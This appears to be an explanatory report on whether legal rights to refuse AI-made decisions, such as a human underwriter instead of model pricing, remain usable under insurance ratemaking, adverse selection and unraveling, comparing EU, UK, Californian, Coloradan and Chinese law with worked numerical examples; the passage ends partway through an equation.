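# Whether a legal right to refuse AI decisions survives insurance pricing and market competition

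## Refusing an automated decision, and how insurers set prices

Several laws let people refuse a decision that software makes about them, or ask for a person to decide instead. How useful such a right is depends partly on how much it costs to use. This is clearer in insurance than in most industries, because insurers' business depends on charging different people different prices.

A driver's insurer prices its policies with an AI model. Before the model scores her, she asks for a human underwriter, the employee who decides whether to insure someone and on what terms. The insurer agrees and quotes her $350 a year. Her neighbour, who has the same car and the same clean record, lets the model set his price and pays $250. The insurer has respected her right, but the extra $100 a year gives her a strong reason never to use it again.

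Her quote is an automated decision if software wholly or largely makes it. Loan refusals and claim denials can also be automated decisions. She used an opt-out right, which lets a person have the decision made without the automated system. A person must use this right before the decision is made. In human review, a person re-examines the software's decision afterwards and has the power to change it. The "price of refusal" is everything she loses by refusing, whether through money, worse service, delay or exclusion.

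The driver is invented, but her insurer is fairly ordinary. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) discusses a 2021 survey of 193 larger American car insurers, run by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents American state regulators. Of those insurers, 88% were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it. The share was 40% for rating, the calculation of prices, and 31% for underwriting. These figures are old and include firms that had only reached the prototype stage. They also leave out a good deal of software. According to the NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), the car survey, unlike the later health survey, did not count generalized linear models, the statistical formulas insurers have long used to turn facts such as a driver's age and address into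 a price.

So it can be hard to tell what a request for a human changes. The *Testimony of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners* (2025), given to New York legislators, lists choosing a customer's rating class and scoring risks among the uses of AI. A person may still sign off on the result. Digital Insurance's *How fairness must be central in underwriting* (2026), an opinion piece, describes software that gathers the facts, flags a concern and suggests the risk class before an underwriter or the company's rulebook determines what happens next. In life insurance, models approve some applicants, decline or reprice others, and refer the rest to a human underwriter. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Declined by a machine?*, the applicant never sees the referral. Some people therefore get a human reviewer without asking, and some who ask for one get a person reading a machine's summary.

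### Three things a person may refuse

The driver objected to AI making decisions about them. Someone else might accept that but object to giving the AI data. In car insurance, the data usually come from telematics, which are devices or phone apps that record driving so that an insurer can price it. California is the only American state that bars insurers from using telematics to set rates, according to CalMatters' *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data* (2026). Insurers there must rely mainly on a driver's safety record, miles driven and years of experience. A bill under debate in July 2026, Assembly Bill 311, would let drivers volunteer for tracking in exchange for a possible discount. Its supporters expect safer driving. The state's Insurance Department and consumer and privacy advocates oppose it. Drivers could decline tracking, but they would then miss a possible discount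 that no driver in the state can get today.

A person may also refuse to let AI act for her. The insurer Lemonade charges half price for each mile that a Tesla drives with Full Self-Driving switched on. It launched the product in January 2026. *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado* (Recamara, 2026) describes how a direct connection to the car counts the miles driven with and without the system. Lemonade presents the lower price as a discount, but a customer who prefers to drive herself could equally call it a doubling of her rate per mile, because a discount for accepting and a surcharge for refusing leave the same price gap between two people.

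Insurers disagree about whether the risk justifies that gap. Lemonade bases the discount on its reading of Tesla's own safety data. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an association of insurers, wants credible claims data on the frequency, severity and causes of crashes and on repair costs before its members rate automated miles differently from human ones. Most traditional insurers still treat all Tesla miles alike, according to Recamara, so for now few drivers pay extra for driving themselves.

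The three refusals are distinct in principle, but one policy can involve all of them. Lemonade uses AI to price policies and process claims, according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). Its discount for Tesla drivers who let the software drive also requires their permission to track their miles. A right to have a human set the price would not change the tracking or the discount.

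### How an insurer builds a premium

A shop knows what a can of soup cost before it sells the can. An insurer sells a promise and finds out later what the promise cost, so it has to work from estimates. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a training text for actuaries, build the premium from expected claims, the insurer's other costs and a margin for profit. In their simplest example a policy carries $180 of expected claims, including the expense of settling them. Printing, data entry and the like add a fixed $20. Premium taxes and similar costs take 15% of whatever the customer pays, and management wants a 5% margin. The premium has to cover all of it:

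Premium = (expected claims + fixed costs) ÷ (1 − variable cost share − margin share)

= ($180 + $20) ÷ (1 − 0.15 − 0.05) = $250

Of the $250 premium, $37.50 covers variable costs and $12.50 is the margin. Because both are percentages of the premium, each extra dollar of claims or fixed costs raises the premium by $1.25.

No insurer can know one driver's expected claims, so it averages over a risk pool, the group of customers whose expected claims together set the price. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Risk Pooling* (2017) explains that larger pools generally have steadier premiums. Suppose each driver has a one-in-ten chance of an $1,800 claim. Expected claims are $180 per driver in a pool of any size, but the actual average in a given year will typically differ from that by about $54 with 100 drivers and about $5 with 10,000. Pool size doesn't change the mix of drivers, however, so claims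 in a huge pool of bad drivers are very predictable but also very high.

### Why competition pushes insurers to sort

An insurer could put everyone in one pool and charge the average. Werner and Modlin give an example in which one company does this and its rival does not. Half the drivers in their imaginary market cost $230 a year to insure and half cost $130, and each company starts with 25,000 drivers from each group. The example ignores expenses and profit. Simple Company charges everyone $180. Refined Company has found a trait that separates the two groups, and it charges them $230 and $130. Sorting customers by expected claims and giving each group its own price is called risk classification.

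At Simple Company, each low-risk driver pays $50 more than she costs to insure, and each high-risk driver pays $50 less. This transfer is called a cross-subsidy, and the company breaks even as long as no customers switch insurers. But one customer in ten shops around at renewal and takes the cheaper offer. After a year, Simple Company has 27,500 high-risk drivers and 22,500 low-risk ones, and it has lost $250,000. It raises its price to $185, which gives the remaining low-risk drivers more reason to leave. By the fifth year it charges $197.20, seven in ten of its customers are high-risk, and it is still losing money. Eventually it must learn to sort drivers by risk, go bankrupt, or settle for insuring only high-risk drivers at $230.

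Real markets move less neatly, because regulators may delay price changes and many customers don't know or care what a rival charges. The direction of the pressure is still clear, and it does not depend on anyone at Refined Company wishing high-risk drivers ill. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a British government advisory body, concluded in its *Snapshot Paper* (2019) on AI and personal insurance that insurers would be at a strong competitive disadvantage if they alone changed how they used data.

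There is also a moral case for sorting. Actuarial fairness is the principle that each person's premium should match their expected claims, and by that standard Simple Company had always overcharged its careful drivers. BEUC (2020), the European consumers' organisation, accepts that personalised offers could bring some customers better premiums, but it worries about privacy and fairness.

Simple Company suffered from adverse selection, the tendency of people with higher expected claims to buy more cover when the price does not reflect their risk. At $180, cover is a bargain for a driver who costs $230 to insure, but not for one who costs $130.

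Unraveling starts with the lowest-risk customers. Suppose three drivers with expected claims of $100, $200 and $300 each pay $200 because the insurer cannot tell them apart. The $100 driver shares her data to get a price of $100, which raises the price for the other two to their average of $250. The $200 driver now gains by sharing too, and the insurer can infer that the one driver who still withholds his data has expected claims of $300.

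In a death spiral, people leave the insurance pool altogether. Suppose three customers have expected claims of $100, $200 and $300, and none will pay more than their own expected claims. At the average price of $200, the $100 customer drops out. The price then rises to $250, the $200 customer leaves, and the remaining customer pays $300.

Lawmakers have two standard ways to limit how insurers set prices. The first is community rating, which makes an insurer charge all customers in an area the same price, or vary it only by a few permitted factors. American health insurers, for instance, may charge older customers up to three times what younger ones pay, according to the Health Journalism Glossary's *Community rating*. Ireland's rule also has exceptions, and HIA's *Community Rating* explains that people who first buy cover at 35 or later may pay a loading. The second way is to require a single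 pool, as American insurers must keep in each state for their individual customers. CMS's *Overview* of the rule explains that this stops insurers from moving higher-risk people into a separate pool and raising its premiums faster. An insurer that put everyone who refuses AI pricing into a separate pool would be doing much the same thing.

A classification ban is narrower and forbids insurers to use one kind of information, as California does with telematics. If Refined Company could not use its sorting trait, it too would have to charge $180, and its low-risk drivers would pay $50 more. Insurers can get around a ban if they find a proxy, meaning permitted information that predicts the forbidden kind. The *Snapshot Paper* gives engine size as a proxy for a driver's sex. Werner and Modlin describe another way around a ban, in which an insurer leaves a trait out of its prices but, where the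 law allows it, still uses the trait to decide which customers to pursue.

### What the driver's extra $100 pays for

The amounts below show how the driver's $100 breaks down under Werner and Modlin's formula. Both the driver and the amounts are invented.

If an underwriter spends $40 of staff time on a customer's file, covering that cost takes $50 in premium, because taxes and margin rise with the premium. The pricing formula doesn't require the insurer to charge the $50 to that customer. If one customer in a hundred asks for a human, spreading the cost over all customers adds 50 cents to each premium.

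People who refuse may also cost insurers more on average. Drivers who expect the model to rate them as high-risk have a motive to avoid it, but so do people who dislike surveillance, and they may drive as well as anyone. If the claims of those who refuse average $20 more, that adds $25.

The insurer may also infer extra risk from the refusal itself, beyond what those claims have shown. The *Snapshot Paper* makes a similar argument about monitoring schemes. Low-risk people have every incentive to accept monitoring, so a refusal may signal high risk, and the lost discounts can make a voluntary scheme effectively mandatory. The paper gives no claims data to support this. Still, refusal would be a convenient rating factor. Werner and Modlin want such factors to be objective, inexpensive to administer and easy to verify, and the insurer already has the driver's request on file. Their social criteria,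 which include privacy and affordability, weigh against using it. If the insurer presumes a further $20 of claims, the quote rises by another $25, to $350.

This presumption could stay wrong for a long time, because if few people refuse, the insurer and its rivals would have too few claims to learn from. It could also become true if the charge pushes careful drivers to accept the model, since the people who still refuse would then be riskier on average.

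Finally, the human may decide better or worse than the model. Here the underwriter read the record just as the model would have, so this part of the price was zero. An applicant can lose if the person is slower or less accurate, but can also gain. A life insurer's model can classify an antidepressant prescribed for migraines as a sign of a mood disorder, according to InsuranceNewsNet. An underwriter who asks one question might correct that error, which could make the price of refusal negative for that applicant.

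The causes need different remedies. A cap on handling fees would take up to $50 off the driver's quote, but the insurer would still be suspicious of her for refusing. Banning insurers from drawing inferences from refusal would address that suspicion, but the insurer would still have to pay the underwriter.

The driver's dispute with her insurer reflects a larger worry about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use the term for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. They expect competition to drive this loss, because firms that keep strict human oversight would lose ground to firms that give it up. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for what they leave out.

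Views on the driver's position fall into four groups. Some people expect market pricing to make refusal unaffordable for nearly everyone, even with a legal right to refuse. Others think drivers will still be able to use the right if the law also limits what firms may charge for it. A third group thinks drivers who refuse an automated decision should pay the extra cost themselves, since otherwise other customers pay it for them. A fourth thinks individual refusal is the wrong remedy regardless of price, because one driver's choice of a human underwriter does nothing to stop institutions from ceasing to need people.

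## What the law lets people refuse, and what firms may charge for it

The argument over the driver's extra $100 applies only if she had a right to ask for a human underwriter, which depends on where she lives. The European Union and China both restrict automated decisions in terms broad enough to include insurance. California's new opt-out right covers jobs and housing but not insurance. Lawmakers have written far more about when people may refuse an automated decision than about what a firm may charge them for refusing, so much of the answer on price is a matter of interpretation.

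### Refusing beforehand and appealing afterwards

Some laws let people opt out of an AI decision, others let them ask for a human to review it, and California lets the firm choose which of the two to offer. A driver who opts out does so before seeing the model's price, while one who asks for review has already seen it and probably dislikes it.

This changes what the right to refuse costs. Suppose 100 drivers each cost $250 to insure, but the model wrongly prices half of them at $200 and the other half at $300. A human underwriter would price every driver correctly, but each file would cost $40 to review.

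If ten drivers opt out before they see a quote, the model would have charged about five of them too little and five too much. The corrections roughly cancel out, so the insurer's only extra cost is $400 of staff time. If drivers can appeal after they see the quote, only the 50 drivers whom the model overcharged have a reason to. If all 50 appeal, the insurer gives up $50 on each appeal, or $2,500, and spends $2,000 on reviews. It would need another $45 from each of the 100 drivers to break even.

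Appeals cost this much only if everyone who gets a bad quote appeals. If most people don't, review may be the cheaper right for a firm to offer.

Review also helps the customer, because she knows what the model would have charged and can see the size of any increase after she asks for a human. The driver who opted out could only compare her $100 with her neighbour's price. A rule against charging people for refusing is hard to enforce when they can't see what they would otherwise have paid.

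When she opts out, the insurer also learns of her refusal before it quotes a price, so it can add the $25 for suspicion. An appeal comes after the quote, although the insurer could still hold the appeal against her at renewal.

### Europe's rule against automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted this as a general prohibition, although the wording suggests a right to opt out. A firm must therefore stay within the article's exceptions even if the customer never objects.

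The exceptions are wide. A firm may automate a decision if that is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she gives explicit consent. When the firm relies on a contract or on consent, she can still ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. In an ordinary sale, the exceptions can therefore mean that she may appeal an automated decision but not refuse it beforehand.

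Germany has used the exception for national law to help insurers. Under its Federal Data Protection Act, an insurer may let software decide a claim if the customer gets what she asked for. Software may also apply binding fee schedules for medical treatment if a customer whose claim it rejects can ask for a person to intervene. These provisions concern services under an existing policy and do not give insurers general permission to automate pricing.

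The GDPR has no exemption for insurance, but a premium may not affect someone significantly enough for the right to refuse to apply. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, last revised in 2018, give the example of prices so high that they effectively bar someone from a good or service. By that standard, a refusal to insure the driver would probably qualify, but it is much less certain that a quote of $350 would if she might otherwise have paid $250.

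Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if an underwriter really considers the case and can overrule the model. According to the same guidelines, having a person routinely sign off the model's output does not take a decision outside the article.

The 2023 SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) dealt with decisions that two firms share. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to contract with the person. Otherwise, each firm could have claimed that the other was responsible. The case was only about credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a company that sells driving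 scores to insurers.

Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit company actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. If it claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

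If software added a charge for the driver's refusal, an explanation like this could help her find out how much it was. But the right to an explanation depends on the decision being automated. If the human underwriter added the charge, she might have no right to an explanation under this ruling. That is an inference from the text of the GDPR, and the court has not considered such a case.

### What a European firm may charge

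Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention prices, but Article 12(5) requires firms to act on Article 22 requests free of charge, unless a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Draft amendments from the Council of the EU (2026), where national governments negotiate legislation, keep this rule. An insurer therefore could not bill the driver $50 for the human intervention that Article 22 guarantees her.

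The text does not settle whether the insurer could add the same $50 to her premium. She could argue that this is a fee under another name. The insurer could reply that the request was free and that the premium is the price of the insurance.

The GDPR's rules on consent may give her a better argument. Consent must be freely given, and under recital 42 it is not freely given if the person cannot refuse without detriment. (A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but is not binding by itself.) If an insurer relies on its customers' consent to automated pricing, charging $100 more to everyone who withholds it would put that consent in doubt.

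The Court of Justice has nevertheless accepted that refusing can cost money. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it said that a social network must offer an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", to users who refuse to let it process data that the service does not need. The court did not explain how to calculate an appropriate fee, and a social network that loses advertising income is in a different position from an insurer that has to pay an underwriter. Still, the ruling makes it hard to argue that a price difference always invalidates consent.

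An insurer can avoid much of this by relying on the contract exception, which doesn't require the customer's consent. The scope of the exception therefore matters for prices too.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

The contract exception applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. An insurer whose underwriters could price a policy would struggle to argue that software has to do it. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed removing this difficulty in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would let a firm automate a decision that a contract requires even if a human could make it.

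The Commission also rewrote the article, which currently begins with the person's right, as a list of conditions under which firms may automate decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to this shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

National governments first seemed to reject the change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. By April 2026, part of the proposal had returned. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note for the negotiators, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition but clarifies in a recital that, under the contract exception, an automated decision could count as necessary even if software was not the only way to make it. Under the draft of 21 May, a firm with several equally effective automated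 methods should use the least intrusive one, but it need not prefer a human.

The next draft left both the article and the recital unchanged, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June. Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, and Rijo (2026) describes the 179-page text in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The June wording is only a guide to that position on Article 22, because governments kept changing the package over the summer. For example, they had left out a separate article on AI development in June, but Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the October text contains one.

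The current Article 22 still applies in the meantime. According to Cornelißen, the European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a draft from two of the Parliament's committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier civil liberties draft.

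If the June wording becomes law, the driver would lose most of her case for insisting on an underwriter before the model prices her policy, because the insurer could treat the automated price as necessary for the contract even if underwriters were available. She would still have a right to human intervention afterwards. Her price of refusal might fall, since her right to refuse would cover less.

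### Life and health insurance under the AI Act

The EU's separate AI Act treats software as high-risk if it assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The Act's high-risk list does not include car insurance. An insurer that uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, assess its effects on fundamental rights and tell customers that it is using the system. If the resulting decision significantly affects a customer, the customer can ask the insurer to explain the system's role.

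None of this lets her refuse the system. The act regulates how the insurer builds and supervises its pricing, and leaves refusal to the GDPR. It also does not limit what the insurer may charge someone who would prefer that a person decide.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval in June. According to Cornelißen, the new dates have been in force since July.

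### Britain's move to appeals

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since gone further than the Council's drafts. Article 22 had prohibited firms from making significant decisions by software alone, with some exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Firms may now make most such decisions on nearly any legal basis for using personal data, but they must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

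The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, such as health information. A firm that bases a significant decision even partly on such data needs the person's explicit consent. Without consent, it needs both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that makes the decision necessary or permits it. A life insurer that uses medical records therefore faces tighter limits than a car insurer that uses driving records.

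The act also defines a decision as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in taking it. It does not exempt insurers or limit what they may charge people who refuse automated decisions. The financial regulator requires insurers to offer fair value, meaning a price that is reasonable for what the customer gets. This might limit surcharges far above the cost of an underwriter, although the requirement is not specific to people who refuse automation.

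### California's opt-out, and the appeal that can replace it

California has the most detailed opt-out right in the United States. The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted it in July 2025 under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), and it received final approval that September, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. Firms that already use automated decisionmaking technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

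The right applies when software replaces, or substantially replaces, a human in a "significant decision". There are five kinds:

- financial or lending services
- housing
- education
- employment
- healthcare services

Insurance is not among them. The November 2024 proposal included it, but the California Privacy Protection Agency removed it from the definition after public comments, according to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. Insurance does not fall under the entry for financial services either, because that entry covers things like credit, bank accounts and payments.

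Under another part of the same package, insurers must follow the CCPA for personal information that the state's Insurance Code does not govern, such as data on people who only browse their websites. Information an insurer collects to sell or price a policy mostly stays under insurance law, so these rules do not help a Californian driver who wants a human underwriter.

Even within the five categories, the right may cover fewer people than it appears to. The CCPA exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what lenders know about their borrowers. It also exempts much medical data.

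Where the right applies, the firm must give notice before it uses the software, explaining how to opt out and what process it will use for people who do. If a person opts out before the firm starts processing her data with the software, the firm may not start. If she opts out later, it has 15 business days to stop.

But a firm doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must understand the software's output, consider the information the person submits and have the authority to overturn the decision. Some uses in hiring, admissions, work assignments and pay are also exempt if they meet separate conditions, including that the software does not unlawfully discriminate.

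The appeal exception lets the firm choose which of the two rights to offer. A landlord who expects many rejected applicants to appeal might prefer to offer the opt-out. One who expects few appeals can run every application through the model and pay a reviewer to handle those appeals. In that case, no applicant can keep her file out of the model, whatever she is willing to pay. How much she loses depends on how often reviewers change the model's decisions.

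### Whether California's price clause reaches a surcharge

California is unusual in having a written rule on what firms may charge people who use their privacy rights. Section 1798.125 of its Civil Code forbids a business to discriminate against consumers for exercising their rights under the CCPA, including by charging them a different price. The business must also state in its notice about automated decisions that it may not retaliate.

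The same section permits a price difference if it is "reasonably related to the value provided to the business by the consumer's data". Regulation 7080 gives the example of a music streaming service with a free version and a $5-a-month premium version. If only premium customers can stop the company selling their data, the company is discriminating, unless the $5 is reasonably related to the data's value to the company. A business that cannot make a good-faith estimate of that value may not offer the price difference.

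Lawmakers wrote the clause for people who withhold data, but someone who refuses an automated decision may still provide all the data requested. Suppose a large Californian landlord uses software to choose tenants, and charges applicants who opt out $100 a year more. An applicant who opts out hands over the same pay slips and references as everyone else, but a member of staff reads them. The landlord loses the saving in labour and still has the data.

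On a narrow reading, the clause does not permit the surcharge. The applicant's data is worth as much to the landlord as before, so the $100 does not reflect a loss in its value. Staff time would be a cost of honouring the right, and the landlord would have to absorb it or spread it over all tenants. Another part of section 1798.125 supports this reading, because it allows businesses to pay consumers for the collection, sale, sharing or retention of their data but does not list permission to automate a decision.

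A landlord could argue for a broader reading. The regulations list several ways to value data and allow any other practical and reliable method that a business uses in good faith. Data that a model can process in a second is arguably worth more to a business than data that an employee has to read, and worth still more if the model also predicts unpaid rent better than the employee does. On this reading, the landlord could charge for the extra staff time and perhaps for the worse predictions.

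Charging more out of suspicion is harder to defend on either reading. A landlord who raises the price because people who opt out seem likelier to miss the rent is charging for the refusal itself, which comes close to the conduct the section forbids. The landlord might answer that it is pricing a risk, not punishing anyone, but it would need to show how that risk relates to the value of the renter's data.

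Both readings are interpretations, since neither a court nor the agency has ruled on a surcharge for using the opt-out. Firms already using the technology do not have to offer the opt-out until January 2027. The narrow reading fits the wording better, because the clause concerns the value of the data and the landlord's complaint is about wages.

A favourable ruling would not help the driver, because the opt-out does not cover her policy. California's insurance law still protects her, because it limits car insurers to the rating factors that the statute names or the state's insurance commissioner adopts, and a request for a human underwriter is not one of them. Even though she has no right to make that request, an insurer there could not openly charge her $25 more because the request made it suspicious.

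### Colorado's overlapping laws

Colorado gives people a right to opt out under one statute and a right to human review under another. The Colorado Privacy Act of 2021 lets people opt out of profiling (automated analysis of their personal data) when a firm uses it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike California's rules, the act explicitly lists insurance among those decisions. A firm may refuse the request if a human was genuinely involved in the decision, but it must explain why.

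The statute also exempts financial institutions covered by federal financial privacy law. These generally include insurers, so most insurers are exempt even though the act names insurance.

Colorado's rule on price is looser than California's. A firm may not raise the cost of a product solely because someone used a right, if the increase is "unrelated to feasibility or the value of a service". An insurer or landlord could plausibly argue that hiring a person to read files is related to feasibility. If that interpretation is right, the $50 charge for an underwriter's time would be easier to defend in Colorado than in California, but the $25 charge for suspicion would still need some connection to the service.

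Colorado's right to human review comes from a newer law, SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. It replaced a broad AI act, passed in 2024, before that act took effect. The earlier act would also have let people appeal an adverse decision, with review by a person where technically feasible. Rulemaking and a pending court challenge could still affect how much protection the right gives.

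For insurance, much depends on how the new act fits with SB 21-169, a 2021 Colorado statute that forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly through algorithms and outside consumer data. The state's insurance regulator has written rules under it for life, car and health insurers. The abandoned 2024 act treated insurers subject to that statute as already compliant. This arrangement does not give the driver a human underwriter, but a regulator checks the insurer's models, which may protect more people than a right that few would use.

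### China's rule on unreasonable prices

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers both refusal and price. When an automated decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, she can demand an explanation and refuse to let the firm decide solely by automated means. The article also bars firms that use automated decisions from setting unreasonably different prices or other terms of trade for different people. Lawmakers had in mind online companies that quoted higher prices to loyal customers, whose data showed they would pay.

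The law does not exempt insurers or limit the right to a list of decisions. On paper, the driver's claim is stronger here than in California, because she could both refuse the model and challenge the $100. Article 16 also helps her by barring firms from withholding a product because someone refuses consent to the use of her data, unless the product requires that data.

Her difficulty would be the word "unreasonably". An insurer could argue that it is reasonable to charge her $50 more for an underwriter's time and, if it has figures to support it, $25 more for higher claims. The remaining $25, for suspicion, looks harder to defend. The insurer might also argue that the rule concerns automated prices, and a human set hers. She could answer that the unreasonable difference is between her price and her neighbour's automated one. The article supports either argument.

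### The laws compared

The entries on price include the interpretations above.

| Law | What a person can refuse | When | Main exceptions | Is insurance covered? | Is a price difference allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Before; after, where the contract or consent exception applies | Contract necessity, authorisation by law, explicit consent | Yes, if the effect on the customer is significant enough | No fee for the request; a higher premium is unsettled |
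| EU: AI Act, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Nothing; she can ask for an explanation | After | Not applicable | Life and health pricing only | Not addressed |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Mostly nothing beforehand; she can contest a significant automated decision | After, with stricter limits beforehand for sensitive data | Decisions with meaningful human involvement | Yes | Not addressed; insurers must offer fair value |
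| California: CCPA rules, binding from 1 January 2027 | Automated decisions on finance, housing, education, work or healthcare | Before, or after if the firm offers a human appeal | Human appeal; some hiring, admissions and work decisions | No | Only if reasonably related to the value of her data; probably not for staff time |
| Colorado: Privacy Act and SB 26-189 | Profiling for significant decisions; SB 26-189 adds human review | Before under the Privacy Act; after under SB 26-189 | Under the Privacy Act, decisions with genuine human involvement | Named in the Privacy Act, which exempts most insurers; a separate statute governs their algorithms | Under the Privacy Act, only if related to feasibility or the value of the service |
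| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Solely automated decisions with a major effect on her rights and interests | The text sets no time limit | Decisions with human involvement or without a major effect | Yes; no exemption for insurers | Only if reasonable |

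## The view that market pricing will make refusal unaffordable

Even if the driver has a right to refuse AI pricing, the law may let her insurer set the price of her policy. On the most pessimistic view, she and nearly everyone else will then stop using the right. Unraveling is enough to cause this, even if no insurer turns down a request or tries to punish anyone. Careful drivers accept the model for its lower price, and the premium for those who still refuse keeps rising.

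This argument is older than AI pricing. It began with economists who studied used cars and salesmen, and a law professor later used it to dispute the idea that people can protect their privacy by controlling their own data.

### From used cars to privacy

Someone selling a used car usually knows more about it than the buyer does. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that this can stop all trade, even when buyers value every car more than its owner does. In the paper's example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times that.

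Buyers can't tell the cars apart, so every car sells for the same price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less to them want to sell. The average car for sale is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay 1. If the price falls to 0.75, owners of cars worth more than that no longer want to sell, and the average car left is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the average car for sale is worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody trades.

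Akerlof thought this also explained why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. When an insurer raises its price, the people who still buy are those surest they will need it, so the higher price may not cover the higher claims. In a 1956 survey he cites, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65. The figures fit his explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, which is that many people over 65 had retired, and the most common medical insurance was group cover, which usually came with a job.

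The owner of a good car can decline to sell it, but a driver generally has to buy insurance. If she drives carefully, she can show this by letting the insurer's model assess her driving. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's (1981) *Good News and Bad News* independently work out what happens when people can prove the quality of what they offer. In Milgrom's example, a salesman can withhold any of several facts about his product, but he can't lie about them. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, she does best to assume that whatever he hides is very unfavourable, so he does best to tell her everything.

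*Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) applies this result to personal data. Peppet explains it with a crate that holds at most 100 oranges. Unraveling starts with the seller who has 100 and wants the full price, and continues down to the seller who has one.

Most privacy scholars want to give people more control over their information, but Peppet thinks this control will lead people to lose their privacy. Even if only the driver can release her driving record, her insurer can offer her a discount to release it and assume the record is bad if she refuses. Peppet quotes an executive whose company was installing iris scanners in León, Mexico: "When you get masses of people opting-in, opting out does not help." Richard Posner, an American judge, had made Peppet's argument decades earlier, but it stayed theoretical because people had no cheap way to send anyone verified facts about themselves. By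 2011 some car insurers were giving discounts to drivers who installed a monitor, and tenants and job applicants were using online services to send landlords and employers verified background checks. Peppet thought patients could easily start sharing data from health monitors with their insurers for a discount.

Peppet also expected the politics to be difficult, because careful drivers who get a discount for sharing their data would oppose a law that takes it away. When a company collects data in secret, by contrast, its customers can all object together.

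### How far unraveling goes when people dislike AI pricing

The sellers in the crate example don't mind telling the buyer how many oranges they have, but many people do mind AI pricing. A simple model with invented numbers can show how much difference that makes.

In the model, customers' expected claims are spread evenly from $0 to $1,000 a year. A customer who accepts AI pricing pays a premium equal to her expected claims. The insurer can't distinguish among customers who refuse, so it charges them all the same premium, which is their average expected claims plus a handling cost, k. Every customer would pay up to v to avoid AI pricing. The model excludes profit, taxes and other expenses.

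Suppose v = $200 and k = $0. At first nobody has accepted, and everyone pays the average, $500. A customer with expected claims of $100 could save $400 by accepting. Refusing is worth only $200 to her, so she accepts, and so does everyone else with expected claims below $300. The remaining customers have expected claims between $300 and $1,000, so the insurer has to charge them the new average, $650. Now everyone below $450 accepts, and the premium rises to $725. Next, everyone below $525 accepts. Each step is half as large as the one before, and the process ends when everyone below $600 has accepted. The 40% of customers who still refuse pay $800.

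Two equations give the same result. Let t be the expected claims of a customer for whom accepting and refusing are equally good. Everyone above t refuses, so their premium, P, is

P = (t + 1,000) ÷ 2 + k

The customer at t pays exactly v more by refusing:

P − t = v

Combining the equations gives 1,000 − t = 2(v − k), so

Share who refuse = (1,000 − t) ÷ 1,000 = 2(v − k) ÷ 1,000

P = t + v = 1,000 − v + 2k

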